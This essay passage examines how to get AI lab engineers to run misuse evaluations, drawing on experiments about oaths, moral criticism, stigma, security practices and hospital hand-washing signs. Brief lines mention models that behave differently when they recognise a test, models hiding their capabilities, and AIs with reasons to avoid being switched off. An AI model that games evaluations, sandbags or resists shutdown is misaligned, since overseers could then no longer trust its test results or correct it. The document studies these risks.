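Much larger experiments have tested promises of honesty. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (2024) covers 21,506 people in the UK and US who played an online game in which they could make money by evading tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, which 44 researchers had helped propose and select.

Ten of the oaths clearly raised tax compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The other 11 had no reliable effect. Neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best, though the experts came closer. A lab that wants engineers to sign a statement before each release should therefore test several versions instead of choosing the one that sounds most solemn.

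An oath suits some safety practices better than others. It could discourage an engineer from reporting that a model passed when the results were ambiguous, which is similar to misreporting income. But it doesn't give engineers more time to run evaluations.

### Critics who say they want to help

A critic can make moral criticism somewhat easier to accept, even after the fact, by explaining why they are offering it. Rösler, van Nunspeet and Ellemers (2024), in *Beneficial effects of communicating intentions when delivering moral criticism*, tested this with 44 people online and 34 in a laboratory. Everyone had said it was important to give money to people in need. They then repeatedly divided an imaginary 20 euros between themselves and a charity, and those who kept the most received a small real payment. After a selfish choice, they saw a judgement of their character, such as "uncooperative",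 apparently from another person.

Sometimes the critic also gave a reason. The helpful critics said they wanted to remind the participant of their own belief in giving. The critics who acted superior said things like "I seem to be a better person than you are." In the online study, participants rated the helpful critics' intentions almost two points higher on a seven-point scale.

A helpful intention made the criticism seem only very slightly fairer to participants. In the online study, it raised fairness ratings by a quarter of a point compared with a superior intention. In the laboratory, it raised them by about a tenth of a point, whether compared with a superior intention or with no stated intention. Average ratings stayed near 2 out of 7, so participants still thought the criticism was unfair.

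Giving a reason had a clearer effect on how people saw outsiders. When critics gave no reason, participants in the online study assumed worse intentions from critics unlike themselves than from critics like themselves, by about 0.7 points. This gap was no longer reliable when critics gave their reasons, so a safety reviewer from another department might gain more from explaining their reasons than a teammate would.

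The helpful message expressed a wish to help, but it also reminded people of a value they had already endorsed. The reminder may have caused part of the effect, in which case "none of us wants our model to hurt someone" might be as useful as "I'm only trying to help". Even the helpful wording sounded rather superior. When 20 other people rated the sentences in advance, they gave the helpful ones almost 4 out of 7 for showing moral superiority.

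### Why timing should matter

An engineer who hears a moral reason to run an evaluation before a release can protect their moral self-image by running it. After a release without the evaluation, running it still helps, but it can't make the earlier decision a good one. Arguing about that decision may then seem like an easier way to keep feeling decent. This would explain why anticipated guilt helped to persuade managers, while criticism of past behaviour led people to question the critic.

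The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. The studies of moral stakes raised before an act mostly left out accusation, while the studies of criticism afterwards mostly included it. People may respond badly to accusation and well to a moral appeal, regardless of timing. Researchers could separate the effects of timing and accusation by giving engineers the same moral appeal either two days before a release or three days after it, doing the same with an accusation, and counting completed evaluations for that release and the next one.

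Blaming one engineer can also affect how others behave later. If teammates see a colleague lose the team's respect for skipping a test, they know what will happen if they do the same. Wanting to avoid blame might make them more careful, even if the blamed colleague becomes defensive. Experiments that measure only the blamed person's response would miss this benefit. They would also miss the risk that teammates may learn to hide skipped tests.

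This kind of deterrence is also the best psychological argument for stigma. Even if a campaign to make work at frontier labs shameful offends the people who already work there, it could deter students who are deciding where to apply, because they haven't yet done anything they need to defend.

### The dispute over stigmatising lab work

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, thinks critics of AI labs should say openly that people who build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, are doing evil. He includes those who lead, fund or defend the industry, and even people who do safety work inside it.

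Miller's main argument is that if critics warn that AI could kill everyone but stay friendly with the people building it, the public will conclude that they don't mean it. People expect parents to be furious with anyone they believe is endangering their children. He also thinks that a decade of polite persuasion has failed, and that critics can't match the labs' salaries but can make the jobs less prestigious. After a period of shame and ostracism, he argues, lab employees could redeem themselves by exposing what they had seen and joining the opposition.

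Some people who share Miller's fears support a narrower stigma. One would tell lab employees that their work is evil, or that they will be responsible if it kills people, but would avoid calling them evil people, reasoning that the label makes it harder for someone to change their mind gradually. Another wants social consequences for those responsible for building AGI, but not for everyone associated with them. Others agree with Miller and point out that ordinary people have often taken part in terrible things, so being decent in private is a poor defence.

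A researcher at OpenAI who works on alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, told supporters of stigma that it wouldn't work on him. He found a comparison to Nazi officials in the discussion abhorrent and didn't want to engage with people who made it. He also thought that radicals often delay the causes they support. One of his critics replied that if the danger is real, the work is among the worst things anyone has done, and that lab employees should be able to understand why someone would think so. The same critic respected people at the labs who recognised how much harm their mistakes could do.

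His reaction fits the research on outsiders' criticism, but it comes from one person who already worked on safety. It is weak evidence of how someone still deciding whether to join a lab would react.

Joe Rogero works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superhuman AI. When software engineers ask him whether they should join a frontier lab, he always says no. He thinks that research at the labs mainly makes AI more powerful, and that most of their safety work helps to excuse this.

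Rogero then answers the reasons engineers give for joining. Someone who hopes to blow the whistle may never be senior enough to see the important information, will probably get only one chance, and may never encounter a moment when the danger becomes obvious. Someone who thinks "better me than a less careful person" assumes that their work won't make AI much more powerful, that it will make AI noticeably safer, and that they couldn't do more good elsewhere. He thinks the last assumption is plainly wrong and names policy groups and independent safety organisations that need technical people.

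He considers joining one of the gravest mistakes a person can make, which is a severe moral judgement. But it comes before the decision, concerns the act more than the person's character, and comes with an alternative. A moral appeal has the best chance of working under those conditions.

*Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic* takes the opposite view. EAs, or effective altruists, belong to a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Prompted by a joke at a party about a friend's job at a large AI organisation, the essay accepts criticism of organisations but asks people not to judge individuals' career choices unless invited. It argues that outsiders rarely know all of someone's reasons, that "people don't respond well to unsolicited feedback", and that separating safety researchers at labs from supposedly "true" ones would divide people who want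 the same thing.

Many readers took this as a defence of anyone who makes AI more powerful, so the author clarified that it concerned people doing safety work at large labs. Several objections still apply to this narrower version. One commenter said that labs can easily label a job "safety" when its main result is a more profitable product. Another said they would tell a friend not to drive drunk whether or not the friend had asked. A third argued that telling people what you think of their work, "in a polite and safe-feeling way", is how you find out whether they have a good answer.

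A rule against unsolicited criticism would protect lab employees from careless accusations, but it would also keep them from hearing arguments they may need. One commenter described meeting an Anthropic developer who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, worked on making AI more capable, and didn't seem to have thought much about safety. A conversation like that could matter more to the developer than to the critic.

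### What stigma could change

Supporters and opponents of stigma often have different results in mind. A campaign could discourage people from joining the labs, persuade employees to leave, turn the public against the industry, or change how engineers do their work.

Stigma probably has the best chance of influencing recruitment, because labs attract people partly through prestige and a sense of purpose. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026), Vendrov, a former junior employee, recalls being undecided about an offer in 2022. After lunch at the company's office, a co-founder took him aside and mentioned having the trust of serious people in Washington who were watching AI closely. Vendrov now thinks this was when he decided to join. A recruiter also asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, as the co-founders had. This is one person's memory of events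 four years earlier, but an offer like this would lose some of its appeal if friends thought the job was shameful.

Persuading employees to leave should be harder, since they have colleagues, large salaries and past choices to defend. Miller's offer of redemption might help, because people are less defensive about moral failures when they can put them right. However, he would have critics make the offer only after months of shame, while the research suggests that the offer should accompany the criticism.

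Miller's claim about public opinion is plausible and fairly easy to test. Researchers could show people the same warning about AI from someone who condemns lab employees and from someone who speaks of them respectfully, then ask how serious they think the danger is. Some people would probably find the angry speaker more sincere, and others less reasonable. The public already views the industry unfavourably. Wilkins (2026), in *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody's So Mad About AI*, describes technology executives as convinced that cheerful messages can end people's hatred of AI.

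Stigma looks least effective at changing daily practice. If critics despise everyone who works at a frontier lab, they despise the engineer who stays late to finish an evaluation as much as the one who skips it, so the stigma gives engineers no reason to run the evaluation. It could do so only if critics distinguished between careful and careless employees, as the critic who respected conscientious lab staff does. Miller's version rules this out because he regards safety work at the labs as part of the problem.

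Social pressure inside a company can also keep people silent. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that AI workers don't raise safety concerns in meetings because they fear for their reputations. Contempt from strangers does nothing to correct this, and might make it worse if people come to see a colleague who raises a concern as siding with the critics.

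### Who stays in a stigmatised industry

A campaign could also change daily practice by changing who does the work. Suppose a lab has 100 engineers who each plan the same number of evaluations. Forty are careful and run 90% of theirs, and the other 60 run 60%, so the lab completes 72% overall. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

Now suppose stigma drives away 20 of the careful engineers and 10 of the others. The remaining 70 run about 69% of their evaluations. If the lab fills the 30 vacancies with people who don't mind the stigma and run 60% of their evaluations, the figure falls to 66%. To get back to the original 72%, the 80 less careful engineers would have to run 67.5% of their evaluations.

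A supporter of stigma could reply that the lab may fail to fill those vacancies. With 30% fewer engineers, it would probably develop new models more slowly, and someone who thinks the models could kill everyone might gladly accept slightly less testing in exchange for the delay. The trade looks much worse if the lab can easily replace its staff.

Research on other industries gives some reason to worry about who would apply. The economists Florian Schneider, Fanny Brun and Roberto Weber found in *Sorting and Wage Premiums in Immoral Work* (2020) that jobs people consider immoral tend to pay more, and that people who are less bothered by acting immorally are more likely to take them. Jiri Novak and Pawel Bilinski found in *Social Stigma and Executive Compensation* (2018) that top executives in tobacco, alcohol and gambling also earn a premium. Frontier labs have a lot of money, so they too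 could pay people to put up with the stigma.

Blake Ashforth and Glen Kreiner's *"How Can You Do It?"* (1999) argues that people who stay in stigmatised occupations often form close-knit groups and defend their self-image together. They emphasise the good their work does, pay less attention to the parts outsiders object to, and question the critics' right to judge them. This is a theory based on studies of many occupations, from undertakers to exotic dancers. Such solidarity need not make people worse at their jobs, but in an AI lab it could make outside warnings easier to dismiss.

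None of this research followed workers through a campaign to see who left and how the others then behaved. AI also differs from tobacco because many people say they joined a frontier lab to help make AI safe, while few if any people join a cigarette company to make cigarettes safe. Stigma might therefore push out safety staff in unusually large numbers, or they might be the most determined to stay.

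### The builders' reply

Some technologists have answered moral criticism with a moral case of their own. In October 2023, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which presents technology as the main source of human progress. He argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and that such deaths were a form of murder. His list of enemies, which he said were bad ideas and not bad people, included "existential risk", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management".

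An engineer who accepts this argument sees a misuse evaluation as part of a way of thinking that causes deaths, so skipping it can feel like the right thing to do. It is unknown whether the manifesto changed how anyone tests models. Andreessen was also replying to decades of criticism of technology, so the manifesto was not simply a backlash against people who wanted to stigmatise AI labs.

The reaction later became more organised. In 2025, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. Moral criticism may have had little to do with this, because companies in many industries spend money to avoid regulation even when no one has criticised their morals.

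By late 2026 it was harder to divide people into builders and critics. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes leading researchers rebelling at their own companies. Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*, summarises interviews with more than two dozen anonymous sources. They said ordinary employees feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful ever to release safely. Some employees suspected their leaders cared too much about winning the race to worry about this. Others remained sure humans would always be able to control the models.

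The article's subheading is "Are we the baddies?", a line from a British comedy sketch in which a soldier begins to doubt his own side. Protesters had gathered outside OpenAI that month, but the employees' reported worries were about the models. These worries may have come more from what the employees had seen at work than from what the protesters called them. Their colleagues also can't dismiss them as outsiders who have never built anything.

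## Safety as part of good engineering

A critic can also treat a missed evaluation as unfinished work rather than a moral failing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, has pointed out that civil engineers have no special name for bridges that stay up. Staying up is part of what they mean by a bridge, and they see load calculations as part of the job rather than a favour to the public. Russell would like AI researchers to think the same way and regard a system its makers can't control as badly built.

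### How the craft frame should work

The craft message about Friday's release pointed out the missing baseline without criticizing the engineer's character. An engineer can accept that criticism and still think of themselves as a good person, or even as a good engineer who was short of time. People also respond somewhat better to criticism of their competence than of their morality. Blameless incident reviews, in which people look for what went wrong instead of who was at fault, are based on the same idea.

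A craft message can also give the engineer a specific task, such as "run the 200 test requests on Friday's model and save the answers", instead of a vague instruction like "take safety more seriously". Developers often need this kind of help. *Investigating Developer-Reported Software Security Testing Challenges* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) analysed 17,743 questions about security testing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Questions about what a security finding means and what to do about it showed a rising trend in its data. Many of the people asking have presumably run a test already, so urging them to care about security would not address their problem.

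Colleagues can enforce a standard of craft more easily than a standard of virtue. Once a team agrees not to release a model without a baseline, its newest member can point out that one is missing without claiming to be more ethical than anyone else. This might spare careful engineers some of the resentment people feel towards do-gooders. But the team has to adopt the standard first. A reviewer who says that good engineers run an evaluation is only giving an opinion if everyone else regards it as bureaucracy.

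AI is least like bridge building in how well engineers can predict failures, set limits and notice when something has gone wrong. Bridge builders know roughly what loads to expect, can calculate what a beam will bear, and learned many of their standards from bridges that fell down. Engineers at an AI lab can't list everything people will ask a general-purpose model to do, and they have no formula for how many harmful answers are too many. The lab may also never find out that its chatbot helped someone commit fraud, while a collapsed bridge is hard to overlook.

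### Asking developers for security

Computer security offers a closer comparison. Like a misuse evaluation, security work takes time, protects strangers and is invisible when it succeeds.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019), in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password*, posed as a start-up and hired 43 freelance developers to write the registration code for a photo-sharing website. Some of the job descriptions asked for secure password storage and the others didn't mention security. After the researchers excluded one freelancer who suspected it was a study, 13 of the 21 who were asked to store passwords securely did so in their first submission, compared with 4 of the 21 who weren't asked.

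Earlier experiments with computer science students had produced a similar result. Twelve of 20 students stored passwords securely when the task called for it, and none of 20 did so otherwise. Many said they would have been more careful for a real employer. The freelancers thought they had one, and most still left security out unless the client mentioned it.

When a freelancer submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the "start-up" asked for secure storage. Adding it took a median of about three hours, so the original omission had little to do with difficulty. One freelancer, explaining his work, said he always wrote the best code. His first submission was insecure, but four minutes after the request he produced one of the safest solutions in the study.

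His case suggests that developers can take pride in their craft without thinking of security as part of it. Sincere good intentions didn't guarantee secure code either. Of the 30 freelancers who said afterwards that they would store passwords securely without being told, 14 had first submitted an insecure solution.

Developers also overlook security when they review other people's code. *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which 150 participants, most of them working developers, reviewed code with two planted flaws. One exposed sensitive information in an error message, and the other protected passwords with an outdated algorithm. Among reviewers given no special instructions, 3% found the first flaw and 21% found the second. Among those told to look for security problems, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Across the groups given this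 instruction, the odds of finding a flaw were about eight times as high as without it.

The instruction made security part of the task, which is most of what the craft frame is meant to do. It contained no moral argument or criticism. One reviewer who did not receive the instruction missed the outdated algorithm and explained, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." An engineer at a lab with a safety team could easily make the same assumption about a misuse evaluation.

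However, both experiments compared asking for security with not asking for it. They show that developers do much more security work when asked, but not that a technical reason works better than a moral one. A moral request, such as "please protect our users", might have worked just as well.

Asking engineers to work securely also doesn't give them the skill to do it. Of the 13 freelancers who stored passwords securely after reading the request, five used a bare version of an old method called MD5 and scored 1 out of 7 for security. Reviewers who received a security checklist as well as the instruction didn't do reliably better than those who received the instruction alone, even when Braz and colleagues had tailored the checklist to the flaws in the code. Most of those who still missed the outdated algorithm said they didn't know enough. Similarly, an engineer who has never tried to misuse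 a model may, when asked to run a misuse evaluation, write test questions that any model would refuse.

### Why developers skip security work

Green and Smith argue against blaming developers for many of these failures, which security specialists used to put down to carelessness. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, is hard to use correctly, and the specialists who write its software libraries often expect ordinary programmers to be experts too. Green and Smith therefore proposed ten principles for making these libraries easier to use. Patnaik, Hallett and Rashid later examined more than 2,400 questions and responses about seven cryptography libraries and found 17 kinds of usability problem, along with four recurring signs that the libraries weren't following the principles.

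Better tools can improve safety practices considerably without changing anyone's attitude. In the student experiments, some participants used a programming framework with built-in support for storing passwords. Of those who attempted any security with it, all but one scored 6 out of 7, while those who had to put the protection together themselves scored from 2 to 6. A lab could similarly start the misuse evaluation automatically whenever someone prepares a release, so that skipping it takes more effort than running it.

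Interviews with practitioners also point to causes other than indifference. For *Challenges in Developing Secure Software*, Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter (2025) interviewed 19 experts from 12 companies. The experts mainly described high complexity, low awareness of security and unsuitable processes, all made worse by a shortage of skilled staff. *DASP*, a framework based on interviews with 28 software practitioners, lists 33 things that drive developers to adopt security practices, only a few of which can be affected by the wording of a reviewer's message.

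Motivation still matters. For *Software security in practice*, Assal, Morkonda and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 developers at North American companies about what made them attend to security or ignore it. Some cited professional responsibility, and others cited concern for users. One aimed to submit code so clean that reviewers would have no comments. Another said that seeing colleagues spend time on security made it seem worth doing.

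The same developer said he put security second because "nobody would blame me as much" for a bad security decision as for a bug that stopped the product working. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to do without blame. He already had a standard of good work, which his colleagues enforced, but it didn't include security. To change that, his team would have to treat a security flaw like any other defect and hold the person who introduced it responsible for fixing it, which they could do without saying anything about that person's character.

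Assal and colleagues use self-determination theory to interpret their interviews. The theory predicts that people do better work when they accept its purpose as their own than when they act out of fear or for a reward. An engineer who runs evaluations because unfinished work bothers them should therefore keep running them longer than one who does so for fear of an audit. The interviews fit this prediction but can't confirm it, because the researchers didn't measure how secure anyone's code was.

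Some companies appoint a "security champion", a developer in each team who promotes security among their colleagues. The role seems well suited to the craft frame because the champion is an insider who does the same work as everyone else. In *Security Champions Without Support*, Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023) followed five development teams at a large e-commerce company that had appointed champions. Adoption of secure practices varied widely between teams, as did the champions' knowledge and commitment, but the champions agreed that they lacked support from management and the company's security experts. An engineer who champions evaluations in a lab would face the same difficulty if nobody gave them time for it.

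### Usefulness and habit

Fairness toolkits are software packages for checking whether a model treats groups of people differently. In *From Expectation to Habit*, Voria, Lambiase and colleagues (2024) surveyed 181 people in the software industry, chosen because they already knew something about these toolkits. The survey asked how useful and easy to use they found the toolkits, what their colleagues expected of them, how much support they had, and whether using the toolkits had become a habit. The researchers then estimated how strongly each answer was associated with people's intentions to use the toolkits and with how often they said they used them.

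| Link | Strength | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usefulness and intention to use | 0.47 | Yes |
| Habit and intention to use | 0.32 | Yes |
| Colleagues' expectations and intention to use | 0.01 | No |
| Habit and reported use | 0.54 | Yes |
| Intention and reported use | 0.16 | Yes |
| Organisational support and reported use | 0.09 | No |

A strength of 0.47 means that someone one standard deviation above average in expected usefulness tended to be 0.47 standard deviations above average in intention to use the toolkit, with the other answers held equal. This supports one part of the craft frame, since people planned to use a toolkit if they thought it would work. An engineer may therefore want to know what a misuse evaluation has caught before.

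The figure for colleagues' expectations is less encouraging, because the craft frame relies on teams to uphold a standard. But Voria and colleagues asked what people thought others wanted them to do. An engineer feels much more pressure from a colleague who refuses to approve a release without a baseline than from a vague sense that the team would prefer one.

The strong link between habit and use may exist partly because people who use a tool often will naturally say that using it has become a habit. Voria and colleagues surveyed everyone at one point in time, so they couldn't observe fairness testing becoming habitual.

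In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, a review of 161 studies, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) say Voria's group found that fairness testing has become "habitual" for some developers, especially where organisations support it. The group's survey of 181 people doesn't show this, and it found no reliable link between organisational support and use.

The reviewed studies provide better evidence of change when taken together. Before 2023, researchers mostly found that developers didn't test for fairness, or improvised a test after a public scandal. Since then, many studies have described companies with established procedures and specialist staff. Some practitioners have performance targets that include good documentation, which makes it a formal part of their job, though others worry that it will turn into box-ticking. The studies interviewed different people, so part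 of the apparent progress may come from researchers finding more specialists to talk to.

### Signs above the soap

One of the best experiments on wording was done in an American hospital, and its results support appealing to a motive other than craft. In *It's Not All About Me*, Grant and Hofmann (2011) put one of three signs above each of 66 soap and gel dispensers. A team that didn't know the purpose of the study weighed the contents to measure how much the staff used in the two weeks before and the two weeks after the signs went up.

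| Sign | Share used before | Share used after |
|---|---|---|
| "Hand hygiene prevents you from catching diseases" | 35% | 34% |
| "Hand hygiene prevents patients from catching diseases" | 37% | 54% |
| "Gel in, wash out" | 38% | 40% |

Only the sign about patients made a clear difference, raising soap use by about 45% in relative terms. But staff might have read one sign and used another dispenser, and patients might have used some of the soap, so Grant and Hofmann ran a second experiment elsewhere in the hospital. They put the sign about patients in four units and the sign about staff in four similar ones, and trained observers secretly recorded whether staff cleaned their hands before and after touching a patient. Hand cleaning rose from 81% to 89% of occasions in the units with the sign about patients, so the share of missed occasions fell by almost half. It stayed at 80% in the other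 units.

Grant and Hofmann expected appeals to self-interest to fail because health workers overestimate their own immunity. They rarely fall ill, and when they do, they can't easily trace it to a time they didn't wash their hands. Engineers who skip an evaluation are in much the same position, because they seldom suffer the consequences. Warning them that a skipped test could damage their careers may therefore be less effective than reminding them who else might get hurt.

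Of the three signs, "Gel in, wash out" was the closest to a craft message, and it had almost no effect. But it only told staff what to do, while a proper craft message would also have given a technical reason. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence against the craft frame, though it is good evidence for naming the people at risk.

The two motives may also be hard to separate in a hospital. ASRN's *Getting Nurses to Wash Their Hands* links the experiment to the principle "first do no harm", because a sign about a vulnerable patient might remind doctors of a core value of their profession. On this account, protecting patients is part of being a good doctor. The differences between staff groups loosely fit this. With the sign about patients, hand-washing rose from 72% to 93% among physicians and stayed at 89% among technicians, social workers and other support staff. However, the support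 staff had less room to improve, and the physician figures come from fewer than 30 observations in each period.

AI developers don't share an oath like this, and they never meet most of the people their models affect. Grant and Hofmann suggest that a sign about "the patient in this room" might work even better than one about patients in general. For a misuse evaluation, the nearest equivalent might be a short account of someone who lost their savings to a scam that a chatbot helped write. The hospital signs stayed up for only two weeks in each experiment, though, and engineers who see a similar message at every release may stop noticing it.

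### Technical readings and codes of ethics

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested which writings about AI safety convinced machine-learning researchers. They asked a small group for reactions to a selection of essays, papers and talks. The group tended to prefer pieces by and for machine-learning researchers, with more technical detail and less philosophy.

A supporter of the craft frame would predict this result, but the preferred pieces differed from the others in several ways. The researchers may have liked the technical content, or they may have trusted the authors as members of their own field, as research on criticism from outsiders would suggest. Gates and Burns also didn't follow the researchers to see whether those who found an essay convincing changed their work.

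Later research suggests that many specialists accept the general concern without knowing the technical arguments for it. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Many researchers could therefore learn more from technical explanations than from another appeal to take the risks seriously.

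A code of ethics should in principle combine professional standards with moral ones. The well-known code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, includes a duty to disclose a system's limitations. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill tested whether the code affected how 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers said they would handle a series of difficult situations at work. Participants told to consider the code made much the same decisions as those who hadn't seen it.

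In the password experiment, the instruction "Store the passwords securely" named a task that developers might otherwise forget. A code of ethics mostly repeats values they already hold, and developers must still work out what to do. The experiments also measured different things, since McNamara and colleagues asked about imaginary decisions and the freelancers wrote real software. Still, a lab that wants baselines would probably do better to ask for them than to circulate a statement of principles.

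### The engineering hat

The philosopher Michael Davis thinks a code of ethics has a different purpose, which he explains using the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch the next morning. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters' joints and let hot gas escape. Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, supported them. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers withdrew to talk privately. A senior manager, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, Thiokol approved the launch, and all seven astronauts died.

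In *Thinking Like an Engineer* (1991), Davis argues that Lund should have made the launch decision as an engineer rather than as a manager. Managers weigh safety against schedules and customers, while the engineers' code requires them to put public safety first. Thiokol already had plenty of managers, and it had given an engineer a say in the launch because it needed an engineer's judgement. It lost that safeguard when Lund decided as a manager.

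Davis regards the code as an agreement among engineers about how they will all act. If an engineer refuses to approve a launch purely as a matter of personal conscience, the company can look for somebody less particular, and the engineer may suffer serious consequences for nothing. But replacing that engineer is pointless if every competent engineer would refuse on the same grounds. The engineer can also say "no engineer should sign this", which is easier to defend in a meeting than "I couldn't live with myself". Professional identity therefore gives engineers a reason to refuse and some protection when they do.

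On Davis's account, a code like the ACM's works when engineers expect one another to follow it. Showing the code to individual developers can't create that expectation, which would explain why doing so changed so little.

Machine-learning engineers have much less of this protection. They generally don't need a licence, and they come from fields with different customs. Many of the developers Griffin interviewed thought people in their position should be able to raise an alarm but not stop a project. An engineer at a frontier lab who refuses to release an untested model can't count on the next engineer refusing too. But labs compete fiercely for experienced staff, so they might find it hard to ignore an agreement among even a few dozen engineers.

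Challenger shows what professional identity can justify, but that identity did not prevent the disaster. Lund had the right identity and information, but he gave way when his boss asked him to think differently. The engineers who held out, including Roger Boisjoly, had no power to stop the launch.

### Craft favours what engineers can measure

Boisjoly's evidence also exposes a weakness in the craft frame. When others in the discussion asked him to quantify his concerns about the cold, he couldn't. He later testified that he had only known it was "away from goodness". He was right, but his argument sounded weak by the ordinary standards of engineering.

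Engineers in an AI lab can count how often a model answers harmful requests. It is much harder to measure whether people will come to depend on the model too much, or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test. If teams equate good engineering with good numbers, they may put most of their effort into the risks with the best metrics.

Competent engineers know the limits of their measurements. Suppose a model refuses all 200 harmful requests in a misuse evaluation. A model that gave a harmful answer 1.5% of the time would still pass this test about once in 20 attempts (0.985 to the power of 200 is roughly 0.05). If people sent that model 10,000 harmful requests a day, it would give about 150 harmful answers a day. The number could be higher if real attackers are more inventive than the people who wrote the test. A careful engineer reports these limits along with the perfect score.

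Civil engineers deal with uncertainty by making bridges stronger than their calculations require. A lab could similarly set a stricter pass mark when a test covers a risk poorly, or release the model to a few users first. For a risk that nobody can yet measure, the craft frame can still support a rule that those who want to release a model must show that it is safe. At Thiokol, the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when the managers should have had to show that it was safe.

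### How to build and whether to build

A more fundamental objection is that standards of craft cover how to build something well, not whether to build it. An engineer can design an excellent prison for political dissidents, and a developer may run every evaluation and document every limit of a system that the world would be better off without.

A narrow idea of the job can keep engineers from considering ethical questions. Griffin counts the narrow scope of technical practice and the industry's fixation on innovation among the barriers to ethical wisdom in AI development. One data scientist told her they preferred to concentrate on "learning and trying to implement AI, not thinking about ethics". A robotics researcher worried that their work might eventually put members of their own community out of work, but didn't look for help with the dilemma because they were rewarded for research output.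 Better engineering would not solve this researcher's problem, because the job losses would come from robots that worked well.

Supporters of the craft frame can answer part of this objection. If nobody knows how to make a bridge of a certain length stand up, a competent engineer doesn't build one and hope it holds. Russell's comparison implies that, by the same professional standard, researchers shouldn't build a system more powerful than they know how to control, however much their employer wants it.

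Engineers can also come to see more tasks as part of their craft. A machine-learning specialist told Griffin that early papers on biased data had been "kind of eye opening", because until then developers had thought of themselves as just running data experiments. Competent developers are now expected to check for biased data.

Standards of technical quality can't rule out a system that works exactly as its owner intends but serves a bad purpose. An engineer needs a moral reason to object to such a system, and a team that has only ever discussed safety as quality control may not be used to giving one.

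### The pull of hard problems

Pride in technical skill can also draw people towards dangerous work. In 1949, J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, joined other government advisers in opposing a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. They objected on moral and technical grounds. Two years later, physicists found a much better design, and he stopped opposing the programme. At a security hearing in 1954, he said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once it works. He said it had been the same with the atomic bomb.

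AI researchers can feel this attraction too, because making a machine that reasons is one of the most interesting problems anyone has worked on. A lab that constantly appeals to its engineers' love of difficult work may make it harder for them to stop.

Oppenheimer was explaining his own change of mind to a hostile panel, so his remark isn't a general rule about how scientists behave. Joseph Rotblat, another physicist on the atomic bomb project, had the same kind of training and knew how interesting the work was, but he left in 1944 after learning that Germany wasn't close to having a bomb.

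Safety also has technically sweet problems. Finding out whether a model is hiding what it can do is at least as hard as making it more capable, and a lab can give the people who work on this as much prestige as anyone else. This should help recruit researchers. It does less for routine safety practices, because running the same misuse evaluation for the tenth time isn't technically interesting. A clever solution to a safety problem may also remove the last obstacle to releasing a more powerful model, so the researcher's pride in the solution and the lab's schedule can both favor release.

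### What the experiments leave open

The security experiments are a good reason to tell developers explicitly that safety is part of a task. Both experiments measured what people did, and the freelancers believed that their code would protect real users. A clear request would very likely make a difference to misuse evaluations too.

It is plausible, but not established, that the craft frame keeps engineers looking for problems after reviewers have stopped asking. The freelancers delivered one piece of code and the reviewers read one change. Assal and colleagues' theory predicts that people will persist in work they have made their own, but their study did not track whether participants did. Of the 161 studies of responsible AI that Deng and colleagues reviewed, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments. Developers can explain in interviews why they think they test their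 models, but interviews are a poor way to find out whether a different message would have made them test more.

There is also no good evidence that engineers run more evaluations when told it is good engineering than when given a moral appeal. The hospital experiment is weak evidence that moral appeals work better. A reviewer can easily combine the two: "We have no baseline, so if the next version gives scammers more help, we won't notice until someone loses money."

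An experiment with the three messages about Friday's release would need a fourth that reads only "The model went out on Friday without the misuse evaluation. Please run it today." If engineers responded to it as well as they did to the craft message, the technical reason would add nothing to the request. The researchers would also have to count the baselines again over the next few releases, when nobody sends a reminder.

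## What resignations and staff letters show

No experiment has tested how engineers at frontier labs take criticism, but several of their colleagues have resigned publicly and said what they thought was wrong. Someone who gives up a well-paid, admired job may no longer see it as fitting the person they want to be. The replies from people who stayed show how engineers respond to moral criticism from someone who did the same work until recently.

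### Leike, Sharma, Hitzig and Robinson

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Lichtenberg, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). OpenAI never gave the team the resources it had promised, according to Fortune (2024), and disbanded it after less than a year. Leike blamed the company's priorities, not his colleagues' character. He soon took a similar job at Anthropic, so he evidently thought a lab with other priorities could do this work properly.

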